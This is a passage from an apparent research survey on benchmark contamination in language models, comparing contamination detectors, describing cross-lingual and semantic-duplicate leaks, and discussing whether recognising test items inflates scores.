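The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. PAWS-X and MGSM rank highest on both tests, which strengthens the case that those two leaked. For the other six datasets, the rankings tend to run in opposite directions (rank correlation −0.6), but with so few datasets this could easily be chance. MILU has the third-highest recognition rate, but STAMP never flagged it.

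The tests also disagree about individual models. STAMP flagged Tiny-Aya-Global in all four PAWS-X languages it covered, yet that model had the lowest PAWS-X recognition rate of the seven models, at 11.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 33.2 per cent, but STAMP flagged it in only one language.

The adaptation may have made STAMP miss contamination. Rastogi and colleagues warn against comparing human-written originals with machine rewordings, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. A model with this tendency would assign higher probability to the paraphrases even if it had some memory of the original. In their data, a simple program that looked only at which words a text contained could usually tell human-written originals from machine rewordings.

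The low rates support the suspicion that the adapted test was biased against finding contamination. With a 5 per cent significance threshold, a test should flag about one in twenty combinations by chance even when there is no contamination. The adapted test flagged none of 77 for MILU and 1.7 per cent for Global MMLU.

A model can use the same difference in style to reject the DCQ's decoys, so signs of machine writing could lower STAMP's result and raise the DCQ's on the same benchmark.

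### Translated, paraphrased and similar items

Even a perfect wording quiz would miss a leak in which the published wording never reached the model. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, created such leaks deliberately. They trained two models on test questions translated into seven languages, then tested them on the English originals. These are some of the scores for LLaMA3-8B:

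| Benchmark | No added training | Trained on French | Trained on Spanish | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 61% | 75% | 73% | 92% |
| MathQA | 42% | 95% | 94% | 98% |

On MathQA, training on a translation helped almost as much as training on the original. The effect was less reliable on ARC-Challenge, where training on the Chinese and Korean translations lowered LLaMA3-8B's score, possibly because the translations were poor.

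The order test flagged only one of the 42 models that Yao and colleagues had trained on translations, about as many as chance would produce. A test of whether a model can reproduce the answer choices found clear signs of training on the English questions but not of training on the translations. Yao and colleagues did not try a wording quiz. An English quiz would probably miss these leaks too, because the added training did not include the English wording. A Spanish quiz might find a Spanish leak, but only if the tester had the same translation that was used in training.

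Yao and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on wording. They replace each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the questions should score higher on the new version, while one that has memorised the answers may choose a wrong option because it has seen all of them as correct answers. LLaMA 2's accuracy on MMLU rose by 28 points, but that of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose by only 1. They treat such a small rise as a sign of possible contamination. However, Phi-2 scored 24 per cent on the original version and 25 per cent on the new one, which is about chance for four options, so it may simply have been unable to handle the format.

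Some leaked items match the test item even less closely. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same job. The researchers found such duplicates for every MBPP problem and 76 per cent of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces.

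Standard filters missed nearly all of these duplicates. The 50-character search that OpenAI used for GPT-4 would have removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP ones. A wording quiz would also miss them, because a model can learn how to flatten a list without seeing the wording of the MBPP problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of problems from one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning questions about long stories. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, the advantage appeared late and was partly due to a fall in the clean model's score.

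In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, the duplicates barely changed the score, except for one kind that lowered it by more than eight points. But the MuSR result shows that contamination can raise a model's score on questions that have no copy or close equivalent in the training data. A quiz on those questions would not detect the contamination, because the model would have no memory of them.

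### Does recognition mean an inflated score?

A benchmark's users mostly care whether contamination has changed its scores. Exposure can change them, as it did for the models trained on English test questions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in a more controlled way, with 2,048 programming tasks that each offered four plausible values. Only a private list identified the correct values, so a model without access to it had to guess.

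Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, giving each copy the correct values for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the values and the other had not. The copies scored about 25 per cent on tasks whose values they had not seen, and exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, so the models could use what they had learned without seeing the exact wording again.

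These gains came from learning the answers. Singh repeated each training record 32 times and designed the tasks so that reasoning could not solve them. On an ordinary benchmark, a model may already solve many of the leaked questions, and exposure cannot raise its score on those. The experiment did not test whether the models recognised the tasks' wording.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, found evidence that seeing a question without its answer may not affect a model's score. They took programming examples from the public training data of LLaMA and StarCoder and compared the models' results on the original and altered versions. Having seen only the inputs, only the outputs, or both separately had no significant effect. When the models had seen matching inputs and outputs together, their scores rose by about 6 to 22 per cent. The scores measured how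 closely the models' outputs resembled reference answers, not whether the programs worked.

The quiz often tests only the input, such as a HumanEval docstring or an MMLU question without its answer choices. A model may recognise the question without having been trained on the answer, in which case the findings of Yang and colleagues suggest little or no inflation of its benchmark score. However, HumanEval's published file keeps each problem with its solution, so a model that learned the docstring from that file would also have been trained on the solution.

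Later training can also remove the benefit. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on data that included test inputs with their matching outputs. After extensive fine-tuning, neither had a significant advantage over a version trained without the test data, although GPT-2 did have one before fine-tuning. But the reasoning models of Wang and colleagues kept a higher score even after reinforcement learning had weakened most detectors.

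No study appears to have measured both quiz recognition and benchmark accuracy on the same items with known exposure. Comparing a model's accuracy on recognised items with its accuracy on the rest would not show whether exposure raised its scores, because well-known questions may be both easier to recognise and easier to answer. The *Hubble* models could avoid this problem because their developers chose at random which test items to insert into the training data. Giving those models both the quiz and the benchmark would show whether the items they recognise are the ones on which exposure raised their scores.
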